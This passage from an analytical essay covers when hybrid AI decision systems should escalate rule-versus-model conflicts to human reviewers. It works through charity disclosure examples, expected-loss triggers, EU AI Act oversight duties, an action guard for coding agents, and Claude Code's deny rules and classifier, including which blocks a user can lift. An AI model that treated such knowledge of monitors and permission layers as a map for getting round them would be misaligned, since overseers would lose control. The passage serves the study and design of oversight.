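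Some parts of a rule don't need a score. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) breaks a legal rule into a tree of conditions, and an expert decides which of them a program can compute from records and which need a language model to interpret them. A program can work out a time limit from dates, but deciding whether an online post amounts to an attack on a group of people takes interpretation, and the hate-speech law in the example also requires weighing constitutional interests. The rule deserves a different amount of trust when the conflict is about a date than when it is about the word "attack", although both conflicts produce the same r.

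Another possibility is to measure how close a case is to the rule's boundary. If consent expires after twelve months, a form that expired three days ago is much closer to valid than one that expired three years ago. This works only for rules that contain a number, and three days is not a probability, so the designer would have to decide how many days count as "close" before comparing the result with p. The conversion is easier when the doubt is about a measurement. If a speed camera's error is known, the designer can calculate the probability that a car was over the limit.

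When the rule checker gives a graded score, the two scores can be close even though both are uncertain. *EduRiskX* (2026), a system that predicts which students are likely to fail, gives one student a risk of 0.42 from its neural network and 0.45 from its rules. The margin is only 0.03, but both scores are close to 0.5, the threshold between the two verdicts. EduRiskX then uses a standard formula to calculate the probability that at least one of the two warnings is right. The result is 1 − 0.58 × 0.55, or about 0.68, and the system flags the student without consulting anyone. A designer using graded rules would need to watch for cases where both scores are near the middle, as well as cases where they are far apart.

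These remedies are at an early stage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on software agents, argues that monitors should return a probability of violation so that operators can choose how much risk to accept, but only one of the studies it covers treats safety probabilistically.

### Tests of disagreement since 2025

Recent experiments mostly compare language models with one another. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one small model answer questions, then scored each answer by how improbable its words were under a second model. On a broad multiple-choice exam, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a 0.73 chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using the first model's own uncertainty as the score gave 0.59. The second model was most useful when the first was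 confidently wrong.

The second model's surprise was less useful when the two models knew much the same things. On trivia questions without a supporting text, it scored 0.75, slightly below the 0.78 for the first model's own uncertainty. For one pair of models with almost equal accuracy, it scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while the first model's uncertainty scored 0.85.

Gorbett and Jana also tried a cruder signal, whether the second model gave the same answer when it worked independently. This beat the graded score on all four of their tests, by 0.76 to 0.75 on the exam and by 0.90 to 0.62 on school mathematics. It takes more computing because the second model has to write its own answer, but a moral hybrid already has both verdicts. The comparison is loose, because the graded score measures how unlikely the second model rates the first model's wording, which differs from a margin.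 Still, it suggests that knowing only whether the verdicts conflict provides much of the information. In all of their pairs the second model was at least as accurate as the first, whereas the charity's learned model is less accurate than its rule checker, at 96% of decisions against 99% on the invented figures.

The size of a disagreement also did poorly in two studies of hate speech. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), five copies of one language model judged each comment, each with different instructions, such as to prevent harm, protect free expression or apply the law. Each copy voted to keep or remove the comment and wrote down its reasons. The researchers measured disagreement by how little these reasons resembled each other, and tried to predict which comments would divide human annotators. On 600 comments, precision was 34.7%, against 33.3% for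 choosing at random. Recall was 91.5%, but only because the method flagged nearly everything, about 530 comments if a third were divisive, as the random result implies.

Combining the votes with the reasons raised precision to 40.1%, with a recall of 84.5%. The most divisive comments were those on which the copies gave similar reasons but voted differently. In a larger test on 1,000 comments, reported in Wawer and Chudziak (2026), *Knowing When to Escalate*, the combined method had an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the size of the disagreement and 0.47 for the confidence that a single copy stated. The advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions.

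Both tests predict where people disagree with each other, which may not be where the system is wrong. A comment that divides annotators may well divide reviewers too, so a single reviewer's decision is not necessarily a correction.

Wawer and Chudziak propose a useful way of sorting conflicts. When the reasons are similar but the verdicts differ, a person should weigh the values involved. When the reasons also differ, the system should first look for more information. A high risk of harm can override either rule. At the charity, the model might approve a request because the caller is a paramedic, while the rule checker lists the caller as unverified. The two parts are then working from different facts, so somebody should check who is calling. If both have recorded a danger to the client and a missing consent form, more facts will not help and a person needs to decide.

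A wide gap may also concern something unimportant. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) studied which aspects of a case a person should score when an AI has already scored all of them. One method chose the aspects with the largest predicted difference between the AI's score and the person's. It consistently did worse than methods that also took into account how much each aspect affected the final result.

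Some organisations may use disagreement only to build a queue of cases for people to check. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit in which two language models assess insurers' web pages and people look at the cases where the models differ. Fixed checks also test, for example, whether a quoted passage appears on the page. Medical and legal cases still need a specialist even when the models agree. The audit did not compare the models with human verdicts, so it can't show how many errors the queue catches. An overall agreement rate wouldn't show this either. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), which used language models to choose studies for a literature review, found that repeated runs could agree on most records and still differ on the ones that mattered most.

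### Which conflicts to review first

The charity's figures show what a margin threshold would do when the rule is the default. The last three columns give the day's total burden, measured in reviews, if one error is as bad as 4, 10 or 20 reviews.

| Escalate conflicts with | Reviews | Errors found | Missed conflicts | Cost, error = 4 | Cost, error = 10 | Cost, error = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
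| No escalation | 0 | 0 | 60 | 240 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Margin above 0.9 | 50 | 25 | 35 | 190 | 400 | 750 |
| Margin above 0.7 | 160 | 45 | 15 | 220 | 310 | 460 |
| Any margin | 400 | 60 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The best threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a review. If an error is as bad as four reviews, the charity should review only the 50 strongest objections. At ten reviews it should add the middle band, and at 20 it should review every conflict. These comparisons assume that reviewers are always right, which matters most in the weakest band. The rule is already right in 94% of those conflicts, so less accurate reviewers would increase the number of errors.

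The table also shows, as the driving data did, that the share of flagged conflicts in which the rule is wrong depends on how common such conflicts are. A threshold of 0.7 flags 45 of the 60 conflicts in which the rule is wrong and 115 of the 340 in which it is right. The rule is therefore wrong in 28% of the flagged cases on a normal day at the charity, compared with about 69% in a test with equal numbers of each kind of conflict.

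All this assumes that the system follows the rule when no human reviews the conflict. If it follows the model instead, it errs in exactly the cases where a reviewer would side with the rule, and the pattern reverses.

| Margin | Conflicts | Wrong if the rule wins | Wrong if the model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 240 | 15 (6%) | 225 (94%) |
| 0.7–0.9 | 110 | 20 (18%) | 90 (82%) |
| Above 0.9 | 50 | 25 (50%) | 25 (50%) |

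Reviewers should start with the model's strongest objections if the rule is the default, and with its weakest if the model is the default. The next table shows how many errors 100 reviews would find if the charity picks cases at random from any band it can't review in full.

| Order of review | Rule wins by default | Model wins by default |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest objections first | 34 | 66 |
| Random | 15 | 85 |
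| Weakest objections first | 6 | 94 |

The low-confidence trigger and the wide-gap trigger therefore suit different defaults. Each works only if reviewers side with the model more often as its confidence rises.

The choice of default verdict matters more than the order of review. If the model's verdict stands by default, the charity still misses 246 conflicts after the best use of 100 reviews, compared with 60 and no reviews if the rule's verdict stands. When reviewers overturn the default in well over half of a group of conflicts, it makes more sense to switch the default for that group than to review more of it.

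A system can also have different defaults for the two kinds of conflict. The charity might decide to refuse whenever the rule or the model objects. The rule's verdict would then stand when it forbids a disclosure that the model approves of, and reviewers should see the model's strongest approvals first. When the rule permits a disclosure and the model condemns it, as with the question about the bus, the model's verdict would stand, and reviewers should start with its least confident condemnations. A single queue sorted by margin would put one of the two kinds of conflict in the wrong order.

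The order of review can make a large difference to the workload. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested this on records of 136 patients. A language model judged whether a change of drugs counted as a new line of treatment, and its verdict stood unless a clinician reviewed it. To bring the error remaining across the whole group down to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients in random order, or 62% if they began with the model's least confident verdicts. The study's own selection method needed about 45%, and an order based on perfect knowledge of the errors would have needed 30%. With the model's verdict as the default, starting with the least confident verdicts was better than random order but well short of the best possible order.

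Strong objections may take less work to review than their number suggests, because many of them can come from the same overbroad rule. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a language model turned the cases on which several models disagreed into questions for experts, then used the answers to rewrite the labelling instructions. If 20 of the charity's 50 strongest conflicts are calls from paramedics, one decision about paramedics settles those 20 and later calls like them.

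To choose an order, the charity needs only a rough estimate of the overturn rate in each band. If staff reviewed 30 conflicts from each of the three bands, which fits within a day's 100 reviews, they could expect to overturn about 2 in the weakest, 5 in the middle and 15 in the strongest. Those counts would distinguish the strongest band from the weakest, but would not reliably distinguish the middle band from the weakest. If the three counts were about equal, the margin would not help, and the charity could just as well choose conflicts at random.

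## Escalating when a mistake would be costly

Sorting conflicts by margin treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but at the charity some do far more harm than others. One caller asks whether a client has collected a parcel. The rule forbids an answer, the model is 95% sure that answering would be fine, and reviewers overturn half of such refusals. But a wrong refusal only sends the parcel back to the depot. Another caller says he is a paramedic outside a locked building and needs a flat number. The model is only 60% in favour of answering, because he could be lying, and reviewers overturn 6% of refusals in conflicts like this one. But if he is telling the truth, the refusal could lead to the client's death.

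A reviewer who wants to correct the most errors should take the parcel calls. But suppose preventing a wrong refusal is worth 5 reviews in the parcel case and 100 in the paramedic's. Twenty parcel reviews then correct about 10 errors, which is worth 50 reviews, while twenty paramedic reviews correct about 1.25 errors, which is worth about 125. This is the best argument for escalating based on stakes, meaning the loss L if the default outcome is wrong, compared with the cost C of one review. Reviewers have limited time, and the confidence and margin triggers allocate it regardless of harm.

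### The expected-loss rule

Under Chow's rule, with reviewers who are always right, a conflict is worth reviewing when its overturn rate q is above C/L. The loss can differ from case to case, so the charity can compare the expected loss, q × L, with the cost of a review and escalate when

q × L > C.

A charity with a fixed number of reviews would rank its conflicts by q × L and start at the top.

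Suppose one conflict in five is serious and the rest are ordinary. A review counts as a loss of 1, an error in a serious conflict as a loss of 100, and an error in an ordinary conflict as a loss of 5. Within a margin band, errors are equally likely in serious and ordinary conflicts, so both kinds have the same overturn rate.

| Margin | Overturn rate q | q × L, serious | q × L, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
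| 0.5–0.7 | 6% | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 18% | 18.2 | 0.9 |
| Above 0.9 | 50% | 50.0 | 2.5 |

The product is above 1 for all 80 serious conflicts and for the 40 ordinary ones with a margin above 0.9, so this trigger leads to 120 reviews a day. The next table compares it with the other triggers. The last column adds the cost of the 40 shared errors, which is 960 a day under every trigger.

| Escalate | Reviews | Errors found | Cost of conflicts | Total daily cost |
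|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,440 | 2,400 |
| Confidence below 75% | about 270 | about 20 | about 1,230 | about 2,190 |
| Margin above 0.9 | 50 | 25 | 890 | 1,850 |
| Margin above 0.7 | 160 | 45 | 520 | 1,480 |
| Every conflict | 400 | 60 | 400 | 1,360 |
| Every serious conflict | 80 | 12 | 320 | 1,280 |
| q × L above C | 120 | 32 | 260 | 1,220 |

The expected-loss rule finds 32 errors and a margin threshold of 0.7 finds 45, but the expected-loss rule costs 260 less. The 28 errors it misses are all ordinary and cost 140 in total. The margin threshold misses only 15, but 3 of them are serious and cost 300. A charity that judged its triggers by the number of errors found would wrongly choose the margin threshold.

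The gap is also wide when reviews are scarce. With 100 reviews a day, ranking by q × L finds 22 errors worth 1,250, while starting with the strongest objections finds 34 worth about 820.

The cost of a review can also change during the day. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI drafts while other work waits, and it values a reviewer's time by the extra waiting that one more unit of attention causes. A check is worthwhile only when the risk of error exceeds a threshold that depends on this value. If a busy afternoon raised the charity's cost per review from 1 to 3, the 40 ordinary conflicts would drop out of the queue, but the serious ones would all stay until the cost passed 6.

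### Severity classes and compulsory review

Few organisations could put a number on every loss. A simpler policy is to sort cases into severity classes in advance and send the top class to a person. On the charity's figures, reviewing only the 80 serious conflicts costs 1,280, just 60 more than the full rule, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which conflicts are serious.

However, the class has to reflect L, the harm done if the *default* is wrong, which may have little to do with how sensitive the subject sounds. Every request for an address is sensitive, but if the default is to refuse, the system has already prevented the harm that makes it sensitive. The remaining harm is that of refusing someone who should have had the address, which is small for a debt collector and may be enormous for a paramedic. A single class for "address requests" would therefore combine cases with very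 different values of L.

Charisi and colleagues also divide cases by severity, proposing that a programmed policy handle decisions that could lead to a death. However, they use the division to choose between rules and learning, and no case goes to a human for review. They also suggest letting the learned part decide by default and requiring explicit rules in certain contexts fixed beforehand. They knew of no hybrid system built in either way.

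Compulsory review is stricter than a severity class for conflicts because it applies whatever the rule checker and the moral model decide. Under a rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building software agents, the agent asks a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the act is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the act would cost more than the agent's spending limit. The guide's examples of irreversible acts include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase.

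Joining the tests with "or" is reasonable when there are only two levels of loss. At the charity, the expected-loss rule then amounts to reviewing a conflict if it is serious or if its margin is above 0.9. But the confidence test should select conflicts with high margins rather than low confidence. If the charity reviewed serious conflicts and also those where the model's confidence was below 75%, it would do 294 reviews at a total cost of about 1,410. That is worse than reviewing the serious conflicts alone, because the confidence test adds 214 reviews and finds only 16 ordinary errors, worth 80 in total.

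The length of the compulsory list matters even more. Suppose one in five of the charity's decisions is serious, including those where the rule checker and the model agree, and a person must review every serious one. Staff would do 2,000 reviews a day and correct 20 serious errors, but the 80 ordinary errors left would be as bad as another 400 reviews. The total burden would equal 2,400 reviews, the same as if the charity reviewed nothing. When the rule checker and the model agree, the default is wrong in only 0.4% of cases, so a review is worthwhile only if an error would be at least as bad as about 240 reviews. A compulsory list should be short and contain only acts where an error would be much worse than that.

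### How the EU's AI Act sorts decisions

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on risk classes. The Act, as reprinted in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, the same two quantities as in q × L, but it classifies whole systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal risk. The high-risk level includes software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit, so a student who fails by forty marks and a student who fails by one fall into the same class. An assistant that answers a charity's telephone resembles none of these examples, although one of its answers could lead to someone's death.

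Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* summary, oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article requires that intervention be possible but leaves the organisation to decide what triggers it.

When software identifies people remotely from biometric data, for example by picking a face out of a crowd, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in some law enforcement and border control cases. The reason given in the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The review is compulsory however confident the software is, so a match rated at 99.9% needs two people just as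 one rated at 80% does.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market before its date generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly.

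### Where the loss figure comes from

The expected-loss rule needs a figure for L, and the published ones are rough. For their content moderation error predictor, Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error. They calculated the cost of a review by multiplying reviewing time by hourly pay, and estimated the cost of an error from the business a company would lose when undetected mistakes drove customers away. That estimate includes harm to a viewer only if the company loses a customer as a result. They also used one figure for every error, though they acknowledge that real costs vary with severity, the reviewer's expertise and how much risk a platform will accept.

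Charisi and colleagues point out that aviation counts accidents per mile, which works because nearly every serious failure in the air is a disaster. For machines whose failures vary in severity, they suggest also counting the damage and the number of people involved. They describe an agent that avoids numbers by ranking principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and choosing the action that breaks the least important one. A ranking can place injury above property damage, but it can't show whether a 5% chance of injury is worse than an even chance of damage, and reviewers face many questions like that.

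People may also disagree about which class a case belongs to. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a guard on 125 actions by a coding agent. The guard is software that either lets an action run or holds it for a person. A language model playing three kinds of reviewer sorted the same actions by risk. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

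The charity only needs to know whether L is above a threshold in each case, not its exact value. In the weakest margin band, where reviewers overturn 6% of defaults, a review is worthwhile if an error is worse than 16 reviews. The threshold is 5.5 reviews in the middle band and 2 in the strongest. Staff who can't say whether a wrong refusal is as bad as 80 reviews or 120 can probably say whether it is worse than 16.

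For the same reason, the charity's result holds even when its estimates are fairly far off. If it estimates the serious loss as 20 or 500 instead of 100, it still reviews the same 120 conflicts, and the total cost doesn't change. If it estimates the ordinary loss as 1 instead of 5, it reviews only the serious conflicts, and the total cost is 1,280. If it estimates the ordinary loss as 25, it reviews everything, and the total cost is 1,360. All of these totals are below 1,480, the total cost with the best margin threshold that doesn't send every conflict to review.

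Underestimating the cost of an error can be more expensive when the true cost is higher. If an ordinary error cost 25 but the charity believed it cost 5, it would review 120 conflicts and leave 28 errors uncorrected, at a cost of 700. It would pay 420 more per day than if it had reviewed every conflict.

The workload is much less stable than the cost. Ordinary conflicts in the middle band have an expected loss of 0.9, just short of the cost of a review. Raising the estimate of the ordinary loss from 5 to slightly over 5.5 would bring all 88 of them into the queue, increasing the day's reviews from 120 to 208. Yet the total cost would rise by only 8, because the extra reviews would prevent losses nearly equal to their own cost. A manager who saw the queue nearly double might mistakenly think that something had gone wrong.

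### When a model judges the stakes

With 400 conflicts a day, a person can't classify each one by hand, so a program has to, and it will sometimes put a serious conflict in the wrong class. If the charity's program mistakes a quarter of the serious conflicts for ordinary ones, evenly across the bands, the total cost rises from 1,220 to about 1,380. If it mistakes half, the total is about 1,535, and the charity would do better to ignore stakes and review every conflict with a margin above 0.7.

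Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The program that judges the stakes reads the same description of the case as the rule checker and the learned model. If the caller's real purpose is missing from that description, the program may underrate the stakes in the same cases where the default is wrong. Reviewing a few randomly chosen "ordinary" conflicts each day would help reveal these errors.

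An agent's own sense of how serious a case is doesn't help much in deciding which cases to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied when language models choose to ask a person. They gave six models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should save. The models escalated 68% to 98% of these cases when they had a hint about how predictable people's answers were, and 71% to 100% without it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer. Even with the hint, the models' predictions matched people's choices only 61% to 70% of the time, so frequent escalation was reasonable. But every dilemma was a matter of life and death, so the test can't show whether the models escalated because they were unsure or because the stakes were high. Escalating nearly every case also doesn't help reviewers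 decide which ones to look at first.

The model that the two researchers fine-tuned to compare costs doesn't solve this problem either, because its instructions always stated how much worse an error was than a review.

### Rare disasters

A few very bad cases can outweigh all the others combined. Suppose that once every ten days the charity gets a conflict in which an error would be as bad as 20,000 reviews, and that the default is wrong in 15% of these conflicts. If nobody checked, the charity would make this mistake about once every two months. The expected loss would average the equivalent of 300 reviews a day, more than the 260 from all the other conflicts under the expected-loss rule.

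The 20,000 is a guess, and the total depends heavily on it. At 4,000 the rare case costs 60 a day, and at 100,000 it costs 1,500, more than all the other conflicts would cost without any review. When a comparison of triggers includes such a case, the result depends mostly on the guess.

The decision to review varies much less than the total. If the loss from a mistake is 20,000 times the price of a review, the review is worthwhile when the default is wrong more than once in 20,000 cases. The charity could never establish from its records that the rate is lower than that. It would take 300 days to collect 30 such cases, and if reviewers overturned none of them, the true overturn rate could still be about 10%. The soundest argument for compulsory review is that when the loss is large enough, review is worthwhile at any realistic estimate of q, so the designer doesn't need to estimate it.

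The same argument can justify reviewing everything, because almost any action has a tiny chance of a terrible result, and a large enough loss makes that chance worth checking. Turan's test set a penalty of 50 for letting a forbidden action run, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 1 for stopping a safe action. If the guard had let everything run, the 31 forbidden actions would have caused 86% of the total penalty. At 50 to 1, a 2% chance that an action is forbidden is enough to justify a review. The guard could rarely be sure that the chance was lower than that, so escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

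Turan notes that the ratio was a choice and a less extreme one would change the result. The mix of cases also affected the result. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous and many of the rest only looked dangerous, whereas real coding agents spend most of their time on routine steps. A designer who gives a very high loss to a broad class of cases has in effect decided to review the whole class, and can skip calculating q.

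### Stakes that change during a task

During a long task, the chance of an error and the harm it would do can both change. Shaikh's preprint accounts for the changing chance of error but keeps the loss from a wrong answer fixed throughout a task. A small model updates its estimated probability of success after every step and hands over to a larger one when continuing looks worse than asking for help.

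It is often better to wait before handing over a task. In Shaikh's simulation, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each of the 40 steps, and the larger model was right 90% of the time. One rule compared only the penalty for handing over now with the penalty for finishing alone. It handed over 68% of the tasks, most of them at the first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. Another rule also counted the value of what the next steps might reveal. It handed over 40% of the tasks, got 96.0% right and used less computing. For most of the task, it handed over only if the estimated chance of success fell below a threshold of 2% to 8%. The threshold jumped to 75% at the last step, when there was nothing more to learn.

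In a more limited trial with real models, a small coding model worked on 257 programming problems and passed a problem to a larger model whenever its estimated chance of success fell below a constant threshold. It passed on 37% of the problems, on average less than a third of the way through its answer. About 75% of the final answers were right, compared with 62% for the small model alone, and the two models together used about as much computing as the small model alone. Waiting until every answer was finished before choosing which problems to pass on took about 40% more computing to reach the same accuracy.

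Waiting does little harm here because nothing happens in the world until the answer is complete. An agent that sends messages or spends money along the way may cause harm before it has learned enough to ask a human. It can put off asking only until its next irreversible step.

Shaikh's version of Chow's rule, which allows for a fallible helper, also raises the threshold as the loss grows. With the simulation's numbers, the threshold at the last step is 0.90 − 0.15/1, or 75%. If the loss were five times as large, the threshold would be 0.90 − 0.15/5, or 87%. A model 80% sure of its answer should finish the task in the first case but not in the second. Because the estimate of success doesn't depend on the loss, a designer could keep one estimate and calculate a set of thresholds for each level of loss. The formula doesn't account for a loss that the system can predict, which would be a reason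 to ask earlier.

At the charity, this could happen within one phone call. A caller asks whether a client still uses the service, then which day she usually comes in, then which bus she takes home. Each answer is nearly harmless by itself, so a system that estimated the loss for each one separately would never involve a person. Together, the answers would let a stranger wait for her at the right stop. The system would have to estimate the loss from everything it had already disclosed plus the next answer, and hold that answer until a person had reviewed the whole call.

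## Settling conflicts without a human reviewer

Triggers based on confidence, margin or stakes pick different conflicts for review, but designers who use them all assume that a person should settle some conflicts. A designer could instead let the system settle nearly all of them. At the charity, a system that always follows the rule gets 60 conflicts a day wrong and needs no reviewers.

Another argument against human review, apart from workload, is that reviewers can be deceived. The charity's address rule protects clients from people who will lie to find them. If a persuasive story sends the request to a member of staff, a liar can get the address by persuading that person. Suppose reviewers see through 95% of false stories. A violent ex-partner who calls 20 times, without anyone connecting the calls, then has a 64% chance of getting the address. If no story could lift the rule, calling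 again would gain him nothing. When review is available, the learned model makes his task easier because it judges the case as he describes it. A better story raises p and widens the margin, so under a wide-gap trigger the most convincing liars are the most likely to reach a reviewer.

### Letting the rule win

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to give the rule fixed priority, so that it always wins. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, handles permissions this way, though its rules concern security rather than morality. Users and their employers can write rules that deny an action, allow it, or make the program ask a person first. According to Anthropic, the program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so an allow rule can't override a deny rule.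 The program enforces these rules itself, so a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program permits.

In a setting called auto mode, a second language model called the classifier also judges actions, using rules written in ordinary English. Anthropic divides the blocking rules into hard and soft ones.

| Kind of rule | What can lift it in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Deny rule set by the organisation | Nothing |
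| Hard deny | Nothing |
| Soft deny | A written exception, or a request from the user that names the exact action |
| Ask rule | A person's approval |

A user can lift a soft rule against overwriting a project's shared history by asking the agent to overwrite the history of a particular branch, but not by asking it to "clean up the repo." A developer can also override a company's soft rule by adding a personal exception. The only built-in hard deny covers sending private data outside. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

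A hard deny works only if the classifier recognises the forbidden act. An ordinary deny rule doesn't depend on a classifier because the program matches commands against a pattern, but it blocks only commands that fit the pattern. The charity would face the same choice, since its software would have to recognise that "the flat above the bakery on Mill Road" is an address.

Fixed priority harms people whom the rule wrongly turns away. Under the losses assumed earlier, the 12 serious errors among the charity's missed conflicts cause a daily loss equivalent to 1,200 reviews. Defenders of firm rules can reply that the charity should write better rules. If 8 of the 12 serious errors are refusals to paramedics, an exception for callers whom the ambulance control room confirms would reduce the daily loss by the equivalent of up to 800 reviews. Staff would have to ring the control room but not judge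 anyone's story.

Whether a rule should be open to appeal at all depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm a mistaken appeal would do. Let D be the loss from wrongly lifting the rule, a the chance that a reviewer lifts it when it is wrong, and b the chance that a reviewer lifts it when it is right. With q, L and C as before, an appeal is worthwhile when

q × a × L − (1 − q) × b × D > C.

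Suppose reviewers are right 95% of the time (a = 95%, b = 5%), a wrong refusal is as bad as 100 reviews, and the rule forbids the act in every conflict. Appeals then stop being worthwhile once a wrong disclosure is as bad as about 105 reviews in the weakest margin band, about 400 in the middle band, and about 1,860 in the strongest. A charity that considers giving an address to a violent ex-partner ten times as bad as turning away a paramedic should therefore allow appeals only in the strongest band. If word spreads that appeals work, more callers will try false stories, which lowers q and strengthens the case for a firm rule.

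A firm rule doesn't prevent an action that it permits but the model rates as wrong, as with the question about the bus. Refusing whenever the rule forbids an action or the model rates it as wrong would cover those cases, but it would also produce more mistaken refusals.

### Combining the verdicts

Always giving the rules priority discards whatever the learned model got right. Jiang and colleagues tried to use both sources in Delphi-Hybrid, which collects many judgments about an act and looks for the most consistent set of them. Its rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".

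Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system splits the phrase into parts and has another language model write paraphrases. Delphi judges the phrase, its parts and the paraphrases. A separate model of common sense lists likely causes and effects of the act, and the rules derive their own verdicts from this list. For instance, one rule excuses a killing if protecting someone features more strongly in the list than killing does. The system then links every pair of contradictory judgments.

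A solver searches for the set of judgments with the highest total score. Each judgment in the set adds its weight to the score, and each contradictory pair adds one point unless both judgments are in the set. Delphi's verdict on the act or on a paraphrase of it has a weight of 3. Its verdicts on parts of the act, and all verdicts from rules, have a weight of 1. The final answer is the majority verdict in the chosen set.

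Suppose Delphi labels an act and one paraphrase of it acceptable, while two rules prohibit the act, which makes four contradictory pairs. Keeping everything scores 8, with 6 from Delphi's verdicts and 2 from the rules. Dropping either side adds 4 for the resolved contradictions, so dropping Delphi's verdicts scores 2 + 4 = 6 and dropping the rules scores 6 + 4 = 10. The solver therefore drops the rules. Rules can be overridden in this system, and it would take seven of them to outweigh Delphi's two verdicts.

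Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on morally charged questions that visitors had typed into Delphi's public demo and that were difficult for Delphi. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on these questions and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary cases. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid makes fewer errors overall only when more than about a third of cases are difficult. A designer could run the solver only on conflicts, which are probably harder than average, but Jiang and colleagues don't report testing this.

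The same team also tried to put the principles into the training data. Annotators corrected Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the demo, most of them about race, gender and other identities, and the team trained a new version, Delphi+, with the corrected answers added. Both versions were tested on 8,094 statements that a group of people has a human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed on 1.3% of them (about 105) and Delphi+ on 0.7% (about 57). A rule checker with the single rule that everybody has these rights would fail on none. This kind of training reduces conflicts with a rule but can't guarantee that the model will follow it.

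At the charity, a solver that combines only two verdicts could not improve on a fixed priority. Even in the strongest margin band, reviewers agree with the model only half the time, so no weighting of the bands gives fewer than 60 errors. The solver would need more evidence about each case, such as Delphi-Hybrid gets from paraphrases and parts of the case.

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, used a solver to combine many people's opinions. They selected 600 highly disputed posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum adopts the verdict of the comment with the most upvotes. Munir and colleagues instead had GPT-5.1, a language model, read the direct replies to each post and record whether each commenter thought the poster had caused harm, intended it, shown empathy or apologised. The model also graded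 each comment's reasoning, which gave the comment a weight between 2 and 50. The solver chose the answers to these four questions that contradicted the least total comment weight, and a fixed table turned them into a verdict. Intentional harm, for example, always puts the poster in the wrong.

The solver's verdict differed from Reddit's on 372 of the 600 posts (62%), most often by blaming a poster whom Reddit had cleared. Human evaluators who saw neither verdict agreed with the solver on 43 of a sample of 50 posts (86%). If the solver also differed from Reddit on 62% of that sample, the evaluators agreed with the solver on at least 24 of those 31 posts. This is fair evidence that the most popular comment is a poor guide to disputed cases, but the sample is small, and Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators were few and fairly similar.

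The solver also settles each of the four questions by a weighted vote, because Munir and colleagues gave it no constraints that connect them. If the commenters who see harm outweigh those who don't, the answer is that there was harm. In the paper's example, one expert with a weight of 50 outvotes ten trolls with a weight of 5 each, but those numbers actually produce a tie. The verdict therefore depends on the weights and on how well GPT-5.1 reads the comments. People checked 400 of its readings and accepted 81%, and the solver can't correct the others.

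A solver returns an answer even when the two sides are almost equal, and enough contrary weight can override any weighted rule. Solvers of this type also accept hard constraints, which no amount of weight can override. The charity could make it a hard constraint that nobody gets an address without confirmed consent or a confirmed emergency, and give its milder rules weights. It could also compare the scores of the best answer and the best opposite answer, and send only near-ties to a person. Neither team reports trying either remedy.

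### Learning the exceptions

If the system learned which exceptions to a rule people accept, the conflicts that come from overbroad rules would disappear. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied which exceptions people accept to the rule against jumping a queue. They analysed answers from 301 people, who each judged a set of cases at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. The 25 cases ranged from a customer who has dropped his spoon and needs another to one who simply wants a sandwich.

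The share of people who approved varied gradually from case to case. If people had simply applied the rule, nearly everyone would have condemned every case. If they had applied it with a standard exception, such as letting people through when they don't want the main service, nearly everyone would have agreed on each case.

Participants also estimated how each case would affect the people in the queue and the person jumping it, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation did the same. Their verdicts correlated most strongly with this last estimate, while the benefit to the queue-jumper made no detectable difference. Awad and colleagues turned these findings into a model in which the facts of a situation lead to estimates of its consequences, which lead to a verdict. Some facts, such as being at an airport, can also affect the verdict directly.

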